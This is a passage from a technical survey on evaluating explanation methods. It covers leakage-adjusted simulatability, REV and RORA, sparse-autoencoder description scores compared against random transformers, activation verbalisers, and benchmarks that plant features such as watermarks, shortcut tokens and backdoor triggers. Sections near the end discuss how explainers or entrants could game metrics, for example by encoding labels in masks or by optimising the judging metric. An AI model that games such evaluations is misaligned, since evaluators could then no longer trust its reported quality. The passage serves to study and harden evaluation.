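If an observer can guess 70 percent of a model's answers from the questions alone and 80 percent when also given the explanations, the effect is 10 points. The observer can be a person, but the team mostly used T5, a Google language model that they trained to predict the other model's answers. They call this observer the simulator.

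The easiest way to help a simulator is to state the answer. One question in their data asks what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard, with the options passing out, death and exhaustion. A model explained its answer with "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". The explanation gives almost no reason, but it got the best possible score for a single example because the simulator predicted the answer only when it had the explanation.

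Researchers call this label leakage too. Here the text itself gives away the answer, whereas a feature attribution leaks it through a one-sided choice of features. Discarding every explanation that leaks would not work because, by the simulator's estimate, human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85 percent of the time on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and 97 percent on SNLI. A good reason often makes the answer obvious, so Hase's team do not count leakage as a fault in itself.

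### Separating explanations that give away the answer

Their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), divides the explanations into two groups. An explanation is leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. If G₁ is the average effect of the leaking explanations and G₀ that of the others, then

LAS = (G₁ + G₀) / 2.

Suppose 60 of 100 explanations give the answer away and raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 40 lower it by 5. The unadjusted gain is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16 points. LAS is (30 − 5)/2 = 12.5 points.

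The adjustment can change the ranking. On CommonsenseQA, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 92.3 percent of its answers, compared with 90.1 percent for human-written explanations. Yet LAS was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human-written ones.

LAS reduces the reward for leaking but doesn't remove it. In the example above, the leaking explanations account for the entire gain. An explainer could even raise LAS by leaking more. Suppose the other group lost 5 points because 6 of its 40 explanations corrected the simulator's prediction and 8 made a correct prediction wrong. If the explainer adds the answer to those 8, they move to the leaking group, and the simulator gets them right, as it did without any explanation. The leaking group's gain falls to 18 in 68, or 26.5 points, but the other group gains 6 in 32, or 18.8 points. LAS rises from 12.5 to 22.6, although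 none of the explanations gives a better reason.

The score also becomes unreliable when nearly every explanation leaks, because the few that don't then determine half of it. On SNLI, the best model scored 6.7 with a margin of error of 4.5. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

Three of the researchers checked the simulator by taking its place on 600 examples. They could predict the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations alone that T5 had classed as non-leaking, so that group contains many explanations that people would call leaking. In a separate test, crowdworkers rated explanations for quality, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. Asking people which explanations they prefer therefore does not solve the problem of leakage.

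### REV: information beyond a restated answer

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) take a different approach in *REV*. They compare each explanation with a vacuous one that only combines the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If b is this sentence, r the real explanation and y the answer, then

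REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b).

Here the evaluator g predicts the answer from the explanation and the vacuous sentence, while the evaluator g′ predicts it from the vacuous sentence alone. Both train on correct answers, and g also trains on human-written explanations of them. If g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.4 and g gives it 0.8, REV is ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the explanation adds nothing to the vacuous sentence, and a negative score means it lowers the probability given to the answer.

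The team compared REV with LAS and with RQ, the unadjusted gain in accuracy at predicting the correct answer. On ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with better explanations, LAS and RQ gave vacuous explanations high scores, while REV gave them low ones. The team also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from four sources for 230 questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the crowdworkers, but LAS and RQ reversed the bottom two.

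A good REV score doesn't mean the answer is right. When Chen's team scored the reasoning that two language models wrote before answering, GPT-3's reasoning averaged 0.92 and LaMDA's 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77 percent of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59 percent. The team acknowledges that REV can give a good score to reasoning that supports a wrong answer, and that it doesn't check whether the reasoning is factually correct.

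REV also needs the vacuous sentence to leave some doubt about the answer, since the score cannot exceed −log g′(y | b). On a true-or-false question, a sentence such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" leaves very little. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows the consequences on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. Human-written explanations had a REV score of −0.038, while the bare statement of the answer scored 0.147. An explanation could score 0.436 by repeating the question. The evaluators are not given the question, so repeating it probably helps g identify which part of the vacuous sentence is the answer.

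### RORA: making the evaluator ignore the leak

Jiang's team try to measure only the part of an explanation that does not give away the answer. Their method has three steps:

1. **Find the leaking words.** A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Integrated gradients then scores each word's contribution, averaged over the whole dataset, and the method flags words above a threshold. The model is deliberately too weak to follow an argument, so it has to rely on giveaways.
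2. **Rewrite them.** A language model fills in the flagged passages once for each possible answer, while the correct label stays the same. "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False" in an example whose label is still "true".
3. **Train an evaluator on all the versions.** The flagged words no longer predict the label reliably. A further penalty applies if scaling the evaluator's outputs up or down would reduce its errors on one version, which discourages it from relying on words that help in only some versions.

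The score is the average of

log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x),

where p is this evaluator and p₀ is one that sees only the question. Both get the question, so repeating it should earn nothing.

Blanking out the flagged words would be simpler, but the grammar around a blank can reveal that the missing word was "not". In pilot experiments, the team found that models could exploit such clues. This leak resembles mask leakage in images.

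The team tested RORA with explanations it had designed to leak. For the question about Chuck Norris, the human-written explanation says that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The table shows the scores on StrategyQA. Its second row gives the plain difference in log-probability, which is RORA without its three steps.

| Metric | Human-written | Human-written plus the answer | Question and answer combined | Answer only |
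|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without correction | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA ranks both explanations that give real reasons above the two that don't. Adding the answer to the human-written explanation barely changes its score. Without the correction, stating the answer earns 0.673, close to 0.693, the difference between a coin flip and certainty.

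RORA still gives leaked answers some credit. The bare answer earns a third as much as the human-written explanation, though this falls to about 6 percent with a stronger evaluator. On ECQA, combining the question and answer earns 0.325, a quarter of the score for human-written explanations. RORA's first step looks for words that give away answers across the whole dataset, so it can miss a sentence that implies the answer only in the context of one question. Training an explainer to score well on RORA could reward such sentences.

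When crowdworkers rated how much information explanations from four language models added, RORA's scores also correlated better with individual ratings (0.36) than REV's did (0.05). But the crowdworkers were told to ignore whether the explanations were true, which RORA does not check either.

Neither REV nor RORA measures faithfulness. In the RORA experiment, the language models received the correct answer and had to justify it, so their explanations did not describe how they would have answered. A persuasive argument written afterwards can score as well as the real reason. LAS comes closer because its simulator predicts the model's own answers, but an explanation can improve those predictions without describing how the model reached its answers.

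### Descriptions of what a model represents

Researchers can look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word), instead of asking the model to explain itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct these activations from a large set of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept.

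An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand. A language model therefore reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description of what they have in common. Three scores measure how well the description predicts the latent's behaviour:

- **Simulation:** a language model uses the description to predict how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
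- **Detection:** a language model picks out the passages in which the latent is active.
- **Fuzzing:** a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent.

A high score shows that the description fits the latent. Researchers often also want to conclude that the latent is something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and a randomly initialised one has learned nothing about language.

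### The random-model control

Heap's team used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. The other two had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a control, the team also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

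They trained autoencoders on all these versions, sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and had Llama 3.1 write and test descriptions of them. On the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The pattern held in the models they rechecked with autoencoders trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million.

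Descriptions of latents in random models can score well because the same word always enters the network as the same vector. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active components z, so that x = Dz for some matrix D. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a mixture of the same few components. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for one word even though the network has learned nothing. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to "trainers" whether the word meant staff at a tennis club, medical training equipment or running shoes.

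A description such as "the word 'trainers'" would be correct for that latent, so it would deserve its high score. But the score would not be evidence that the network had learned a concept.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random models by measuring the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to stay low. Entropy is not enough on its own, because it was also high in the noise control, where latents responded to many tokens for no describable reason. Only trained models had latents with both high entropy and accurate descriptions.

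Earlier results were more favourable to the scores. Heap's team cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which the scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers. The results from Heap's team partly agree, since random versions of their smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap's team reply that chess differs from language. A rare word usually has a specific meaning, so even a random network that preserves words will seem to contain concepts, but a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

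These results do not show that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models, as Heap and colleagues say explicitly. Their experiments cover one family of models and use one model to write the descriptions. They recommend routinely running the same procedure on a random model to see how much of a score requires training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares these autoencoders with random baselines.

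### Putting another model's activations into words

A newer approach gives the activations of one language model (the target) to another (the verbaliser), which answers questions about them in plain language. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether the answers reveal anything we could not learn from the target's input text.

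Li's team studied two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the verbaliser while it processes a prompt. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions from the activations of the whole text. In existing tests, the target processes a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. As a control, the team gave the verbaliser the text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question when the target and verbaliser are copies of the same model.

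| What the verbaliser receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the whole text (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| Activation of one token (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| The text, without activations | 64% | 68% |

The verbaliser can supply the fact that the United States uses the dollar, so it only needs to identify which country the text mentions, and it can do that from the activations. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations. Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstruction, and its average accuracy was again 64 percent. LIT could therefore pass these tests by recovering the text and answering with facts it learned in training.

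That doesn't prove that LIT works this way. When the two models know the same facts, a correct answer could come from either. Li's team therefore trained target models on invented facts about fictional people, such as their country and favourite food. When the facts matched what a person's name suggested, LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. After the team shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 percent. When the names and the facts were both made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six kinds of fact, although the target had learned them.

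The zeros are not conclusive, because a model can have learned a fact without representing it in the layers that the verbaliser reads. In a more informative reverse experiment, the team taught the invented facts to the verbaliser and compared a target that had also learned them with one that had not. Average accuracy was 35 percent for Patchscopes and 24 percent for LIT with the first target, and 37 and 27 percent with the second, for which a faithful description would contain none of these facts. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, but whether the target had learned the facts made no visible difference to accuracy.

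A test of a verbaliser should therefore measure its improvement over the text-only control, just as simulatability tests subtract how well the observer predicts the answer from the question alone. The test should also use facts that only one of the two models has learned. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the two models answer differently and checking whether the target's activations change the verbaliser's answer.

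Using two different models would make such questions easy to find, but the methods barely work when the models differ. When Ministral described Llama 3's activations, LIT's average accuracy fell to about 8 percent. All the main experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, so larger verbalisers may do better. They would also have more facts stored in their own weights, which makes the text-only control more important.

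## Benchmarks with a known correct answer

Removing features cannot always show which ones a model used. If a model needs only one of two features, A or B, and an input contains both, removing A and then B changes the output only at the second step. A removal score therefore assigns no importance to A and all of it to B. Removing B first would reverse the result, although the model uses the two features in the same way.

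Zhou and colleagues make this argument about removal scores in general. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised the same objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* for graphs whose class depends on whether they contain either of two shapes. Both teams recommend instead inserting a feature into the data, arranging the labels so that an accurate model has to use it, and checking whether explanations highlight it.

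### Reassigning the labels

Adding a watermark to the X-rays of cancer patients would not be enough, because a model could ignore it and rely on the tissue. Zhou's team therefore weaken the link between the original images and their labels:

1. Take images from two classes, such as two similar species of tern.
2. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. If r is 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original photographs predicts them.
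3. Alter the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image.
4. Train a model and measure its accuracy on new images. Without the watermark, its expected accuracy cannot exceed the larger of r and 1 − r.
5. Add up the absolute importance scores of all pixels, and calculate what share of the total falls in the region where the watermark can appear.

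With r at 0.5 and 200 test images, the chance of guessing 95 percent of the labels correctly is less than one in 10⁴³, so a model that accurate must be using the watermark.

The region in step 5 has to cover every place that could differ between the labels. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model may recognise negative images by the missing watermark at the top, so an explanation that highlights the empty top edge can be correct. A benchmark that accepted only the bottom edge would count that explanation as an error.

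The team trained 100 models, each on images of two similar bird species with one of five alterations: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. They kept the 70 percent of models that were over 95 percent accurate and explained their predictions with gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. A correct explanation should put nearly all its importance inside the altered region, but no method did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 percent of its importance inside regions that covered 40 percent of the image, compared with the 40 percent expected from a random map.

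This measure is strict because small scores on thousands of irrelevant pixels can add up to a large share of the total. A map whose brightest pixels all lie on the watermark could still score badly, even though a user would probably read it correctly.

Zhou's team also raised r, so that the original photographs became useful again. Shapley values can be used to calculate the minimum share of importance that the alteration should receive. Suppose r is 0.8 and the model is perfect. The alteration raises accuracy by 50 points over guessing when it is the only evidence, and by at least 20 points when the model already has the original features, for an average of at least 35. The original features add at most 30 points on their own and nothing once the alteration is known, for an average of at most 15. The alteration should therefore receive at least 35/50, or 70 percent, of the importance. SHAP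 is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but its scores fell as expected with rising r only when the alteration was a watermark.

Attention weights did worse in a similar test on text. The team gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97 percent accurate, yet articles received only 8.6 percent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. This may be because the network mixes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the weight on a nearby noun may partly reflect the article. A reader who sees only the highlighted noun would still miss what the model had learned.

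### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, left the original labels alone and added new examples. They copied texts from two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, inserted made-up tokens into the copies, and let those tokens determine the label. The copies made each dataset 20 percent larger, so the models had to learn the real task as well as the shortcut. The team planted three kinds of shortcut:

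- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Two accuracy tests showed that the models used the shortcuts. On test sets where every example contained a shortcut, models trained with that shortcut were at least 99.7 percent accurate. Models trained only on the original data scored 50 percent on the same examples, so nothing else in those texts helped predict the label.

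The table shows results for IMDB, the dataset with the longer film reviews. Precision is the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranks first (for the single-token shortcut) or in the top two (for the others). The team tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word.

| Method | Network | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
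| Size of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient size is the best of these methods for BERT, but on the LSTM it finds only about half of each two-token shortcut. A method that always found one token and missed the other would score 0.50. All three methods score at least 0.99 on the LSTM's single-token shortcut, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. In the token-in-context task, the third token is a control-flow feature because it determines whether the other two matter.

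Small choices in how a method is set up can also change its score. A gradient has many components for each token, and the scores above use their overall size. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components instead, positive and negative ones could cancel, and BERT's precision on the single-token task fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. All these results come from a single training run per model, so a small difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

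### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model, so that a certain pattern, the trigger, forces a certain prediction. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use backdoors to create known answers. Their benchmark, BackX, has five steps:

1. Stamp a trigger on some of the training images, change their labels to one target class, and train a model on the mixture.
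2. Stamp the trigger on a test image from another class, so that the model predicts the target class.
3. Apply an attribution method to that prediction.
4. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the unstamped image.
5. Run the model on the repaired image.

If the method found the trigger, the repair erases it and should restore the original prediction. The attack success rate is the share of repaired images that the model still assigns to the target class, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the method selected. Another score measures how far the outputs for the target class and the true class return to their values for the unstamped image.

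The trigger controls these models. With the trigger at half visibility, they assigned at least 99.8 percent of stamped images to the target class, compared with under 1 percent for ordinary models. Their accuracy on unstamped images was at most 1.5 points lower than that of ordinary models.

Yang's team claim that BackX limits mask leakage, in which the shape of a removed region gives away the class. ROAR leaves a visible gap, but BackX fills the gap with real pixels that contain no extra information about the target class. The team also offer a proof that the leak is harmless if the mask S tells us almost nothing about the class c. If x̂ is the repaired image, they conclude that

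I(x̂; c) ≈ I(x̂; c | S).

This does not follow. Suppose S and x̂ are independent coin flips, and c records whether they differ. The mask alone gives no information about c, but the left side is 0 bits and the right side is 1 bit. A better reason to expect little leakage is that BackX never retrains the model on repaired images, so the model cannot learn what the shape of a repair means.

A half-erased trigger is still an unusual input, and the team accept they have not fully removed this problem. Trigger recall avoids the problem because it only compares pixels.

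The benchmark covered nine methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. Gradient methods and path methods, which add up gradients along a path, generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad, whose maps start at low resolution. The plain gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while the path methods did best on traffic signs and varied less between datasets. All nine were better at lowering the output for the target class than at restoring the true class. More visible triggers were not easier to find, which agrees with Zhou's results for nearly every method and alteration.

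The settings affected these scores too. Gradient methods scored higher when Yang and colleagues ignored the sign of the importance scores, and Grad-CAM tended to do better when it explained probabilities instead of raw outputs. The team chose settings for each family partly from its BackX results and then ranked the methods on BackX, so the ranking may be somewhat optimistic. They left out LIME and SHAP as unreliable and computationally demanding, so the ranking omits the method that did best in Zhou's image tests.

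### When the model does not use the planted feature

A planted feature is the correct answer only if the model relies on it. In a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, the background perfectly predicted whether an image showed a dog or a bird, and the benchmark counted only the background as correct. Zhou's team found that a model trained on those images could be highly accurate using the background alone, the animal alone or both, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been right. Cutting the animal out of the image doesn't show whether the model relies on the background alone, because the hole keeps the animal's outline.

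The check is to measure how accurate a model can be without the planted feature. Label reassignment limits that accuracy by design, and Bastings's team measured it using their models trained on the original data. The planted answer can also be scored as an explanation. *GInX-Eval* (2023) scores it alongside a random explanation and an inverted one that gives the most weight to whatever the planted answer leaves out. If the planted answer does not beat those two on a score based on the model's predictions, either the model is not using it or the score is unreliable.

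In a common synthetic-graph benchmark, researchers attach a small shape to a random graph, and the shape determines the graph's class. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* lists several problems that Faber and colleagues found with such tests.

When each graph in a benchmark contains either a house or a ring, a model may learn to look only for the house and answer "ring" whenever it finds none. An explanation of a "ring" prediction that omits the ring is then faithful, but the benchmark marks it wrong. Running the model on graphs with neither shape reveals this problem, because it will still answer "ring".

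A model may also need only part of a shape. If it can identify a house by the roof, a faithful explanation need not include the walls. Researchers can check for this by deleting parts of the shape and seeing whether the model stays accurate, or avoid it by planting a feature whose parts are useless on their own, such as Bastings's ordered pair.

A poorly trained model causes errors that have nothing to do with the explainer, so a benchmark should only use models that have learned the task. Even perfect accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned the intended solution if the task has a second one. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second solution in three of the four synthetic tasks they examined. In BA2Motif, for instance, graphs in one class contain a house and graphs in the other contain a ring of five nodes. The house has one more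 edge than the ring, so every house graph averages 2.08 connections per node and every ring graph averages exactly 2. A model can classify the graphs perfectly from this average without recognising either shape.

The team trained three types of graph network on the task, and all reached 100 percent accuracy. The team then scored the explanations against the planted shapes and against a new answer, the nodes with more than three connections. A score of 1 is perfect, and random explanations score about 0.5.

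| Network | Integrated gradients, planted shapes | Integrated gradients, new answer | CAM, planted shapes | CAM, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| GC | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Someone who tested CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, only on GESN would have blamed the method for its score of 0.77, although it seems to have described that network correctly. Fontanesi and colleagues found the second solution by investigating the low scores, so the perfect scores are not fully independent evidence for it. They also suspect that integrated gradients favours well-connected nodes whatever the network does. A more direct test of the second solution would be to add an edge to the random part of a ring graph. A model that relied on the average would then change its prediction to "house".

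The fourth task had no such solution. Its classes differ in the colour of the house, and the average number of connections has the same range in both. On this task, integrated gradients and CAM scored at least 0.94 on every network. Training a very simple classifier on summary statistics, such as the number of edges, would have exposed the flaw in the other three tasks before anyone compared explainers.

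### Finding the answer without the model

An explanation method can easily find a conspicuous feature without using the model. For example, an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, would outline the white letters of a watermark. It could score well on a benchmark with planted watermarks, even though its output would be the same for a model that ignored them.

On graphs, the equivalent is PageRank, which ranks nodes by how well connected they are. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual synthetic datasets as inadequate. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, it found that simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat purpose-built explainers on those datasets. A benchmark should therefore include baselines that never use the model, and explainers should have to beat them. Yang's team had a similar problem with invisible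 triggers on ImageNet, where repairing randomly chosen pixels was enough to break the trigger, so they dropped ImageNet from those tests.

Another check is to change the model and keep the image. Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 randomising a model's weights to see whether its explanations change. The same comparison works with a model that never learned the planted feature. If a method still highlights the watermark for that model, it is responding to the image.

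Researchers can also plant a decoy that looks like the real feature but has no connection to the label. In another version of the beer reviews, Zhou's team made the articles in one half of each review match the label and filled the other half with a randomly chosen article. They tested models that select words and predict from those words alone. When every article matched the label, these models had selected articles almost perfectly. With the decoys, they still selected almost only articles, but some of these were decoys. The problem was worse for a selector trained by reinforcement learning, which also missed some useful articles.

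In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber's team built three new graph datasets, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid the problems they had found. No method did well on all three.

### From planted features to natural ones

Some natural shortcuts closely resemble planted ones. Earlier studies that Bastings's team cites found that sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews can learn to ignore most of the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". The numbers matter only together and in order, like the tokens in the ordered pair. Encouragingly, LIME reliably found single planted tokens and had earlier exposed a newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", which nobody had planted.

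*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that, on three graph datasets with known answers, explainers that agreed better with those answers also tended to score better on a combined measure of necessity and sufficiency. The paper concludes that this measure can rank explainers where no answer is known. But the correlation was measured only on datasets with known answers, so it doesn't show that the ranking holds on datasets without them, and the two kinds of score should disagree for a rule like "A or B".

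Rankings of explainers often change between datasets. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a generator of synthetic graphs designed to avoid Faber's pitfalls. The explainer SubgraphX did best on the generated graphs, but gradient methods did best on three real datasets. Explainers also failed on graphs where the correct explanation was large, so success with a five-node house is weak evidence of success on predictions that depend on much of the graph. Amara and colleagues drew up a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but when they tried it on a new dataset, the best explainer was not in any of the tree's recommendations.

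Planting a feature may also change the model. Other researchers have found that backdoored networks represent stamped and ordinary images differently in their hidden layers. Yang's team leave the effect on attribution tests to future work. A prediction based on a trigger that overrides the rest of the image is probably easier to attribute than a diagnosis based on many weak, correlated signs.

Newer benchmarks with planted answers are closer to real data but still differ from it. A 2026 test by Ellinson and colleagues used real credit card records but artificial labels. Azzolin and colleagues, also in 2026, knew which features were relevant for coloured graphs and digits but not for molecules.

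Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before interpreting a real model. Developers who suspect that an X-ray classifier uses timestamps would first train a similar classifier that has to use them, then check whether their chosen explanation method highlights the timestamps. If the method misses them, the developers have good reason not to trust it when it finds nothing in the real model. A method that passes can find timestamps in that kind of network with those settings, but it may still miss a subtler artefact that nobody planted. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features, which would make the dry run harder to pass and more informative.

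## How to design and test a robust benchmark

A planted feature supplies a correct answer, but benchmark organisers still have to choose the models, the evaluator, the size of the explanations and the scoring rule. Careless choices make the shortcuts possible again. The safer choices have drawbacks, usually more computing time or less generality.

### What the explanation is for

Organisers should begin by writing down what readers will take an explanation to mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight faithfulness metrics in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the change in output that counts in the explanation's favour, and the rule that combines the comparisons into one number. They argue that the metrics disagree because these parts differ, so each metric measures a different quantity. If so, more careful measurement cannot settle which metric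 is right, and organisers have to justify their choice of each part by how people will use the explanation.

An explanation's intended use can narrow the options for designing a benchmark, as it does for credit denial notices. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in a notice by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Shapley values divide the difference between the two scores among factors such as credit history, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. A benchmark should compare notices with the same number of reasons and replace an applicant's values with those of a realistic applicant instead of zeros. The choice of reference remains open. The official guidance on the US rules gives two examples, one using applicants at or slightly above the passing score and the other using all applicants.

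An explanation's intended use also determines whether an evaluator should predict the model's outputs, as in an audit of a lender, or the real labels, as in a search for signs of a disease. Designing a benchmark for one use makes it clear what its scores mean, but those scores give little information about other uses.

### Fixing the model

If the explanations concern a model, the organisers should publish its exact weights and score every method on that same model. Otherwise a change in the model can look like a better explanation, as it did with the wrapper that detects missing words.

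Comparisons of explanation methods can go wrong even when nobody manipulates them. Some metrics test stability, meaning whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests often measure the model's weakness instead of the explainer's. When they added random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and with noise up to 0.06 it misclassified 85 percent. A faithful explanation should change when the prediction does, so a stability test on these copies would penalise faithful methods. The paper's own metric compares only inputs for which the model's output is similar.

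If a benchmark uses a single fixed model, that model's quirks may determine the ranking. Organisers can reduce this risk by using several fixed models, trained from different random starts, and reporting the ranking for each.

### The evaluator and the size of explanations

If the metric uses a separate evaluator, the organisers should train it on random selections that no explainer influenced. They should then check its calibration. For example, labels to which it assigns a probability of 80 percent should be correct about 80 percent of the time.

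One way to run this check is to shuffle an explainer's masks, so that each goes to a different, randomly chosen input. A shuffled mask carries no information about its new input, so a good evaluator should be well calibrated on these pairs. If it is well calibrated on the shuffled pairs but not on the original ones, encoding is a likely cause. In the coin example, an exact evaluator that sees only a or b is 70 percent confident. It is right 70 percent of the time with shuffled masks, but 90 percent with the encoder's own masks. The check can raise false alarms, because an explainer may happen to select values on which the evaluator is unusually inaccurate.

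A benchmark should compare explanations of the same size, since showing the whole input gives the best possible score on most sufficiency metrics. For images, matching the number of pixels is not enough, because one large patch hides more than the same number of scattered pixels. Having every method select blocks from the same fixed grid reduces this difference.

A strict size limit can favour encoders, so the organisers should score explanations at several sizes, including one large enough to hold the known answer, although this multiplies the computation.

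### Keeping entrants from optimising against the benchmark

Keeping an evaluator's weights secret is weak protection, because Hsia and colleagues could fool an evaluator using copies of it they trained themselves. Organisers can also hold back the test inputs, use evaluators with different architectures and train new ones for every round. If entrants submit code instead of finished explanations, they never see the test inputs.

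These measures make results harder to compare and to check. The organisers have to rerun old entries whenever the evaluators change, and outsiders cannot reproduce a score until the organisers retire an evaluator and publish it.

Even without an attack, a method can have an unfair advantage if it optimises the metric used to judge it. Kiourti and colleagues describe a paper that introduced both a robustness metric and GreedyAS, an attribution method that optimises it. GreedyAS should do well on that metric, so a high score would be weak evidence of its quality. Entrants should declare which metrics their methods optimise, and the organisers should judge those methods on others.

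Reporting several scores helps only if the scores fail in different ways. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend on how the model responds to missing words, which is why one wrapper could raise both. A more varied set would include an evaluator's log-probability, a penalty for encoding such as the one in STRIPE-X, and the share of a planted feature that the explanation recovers. If these were averaged, a high score on one could offset a failure on another. Setting a minimum for each is safer, though there may then be no single winner. The organisers have to fix the minimums in advance, or they could choose the winner by adjusting them.

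### Testing the metric before ranking methods

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) recommends studying how a metric might be gamed before relying on it. Benchmark organisers can do this by submitting explanations whose quality they already know.

| Test entry | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The known correct explanation | At or near the top | The metric rejects good explanations, or the model does not use the planted feature |
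| Planted encoders | Below the correct explanation | The selection gives away the label, or the evaluator has errors that an explainer can exploit |
| A random selection | At chance level | The score depends on the size or shape of the gaps, or on the model's response to them |
| The same selection for every input | Well below the correct explanation | The important features are always in the same place, or the metric measures only stability |
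| An edge detector | No better than random patches of similar shape | The metric responds to the structure of the image |
| An explanation of a randomised model | Well below an explanation of the real model | The score does not depend on what the model learned |
| A blurred random map | The same as the unblurred map | The metric favours smooth maps |

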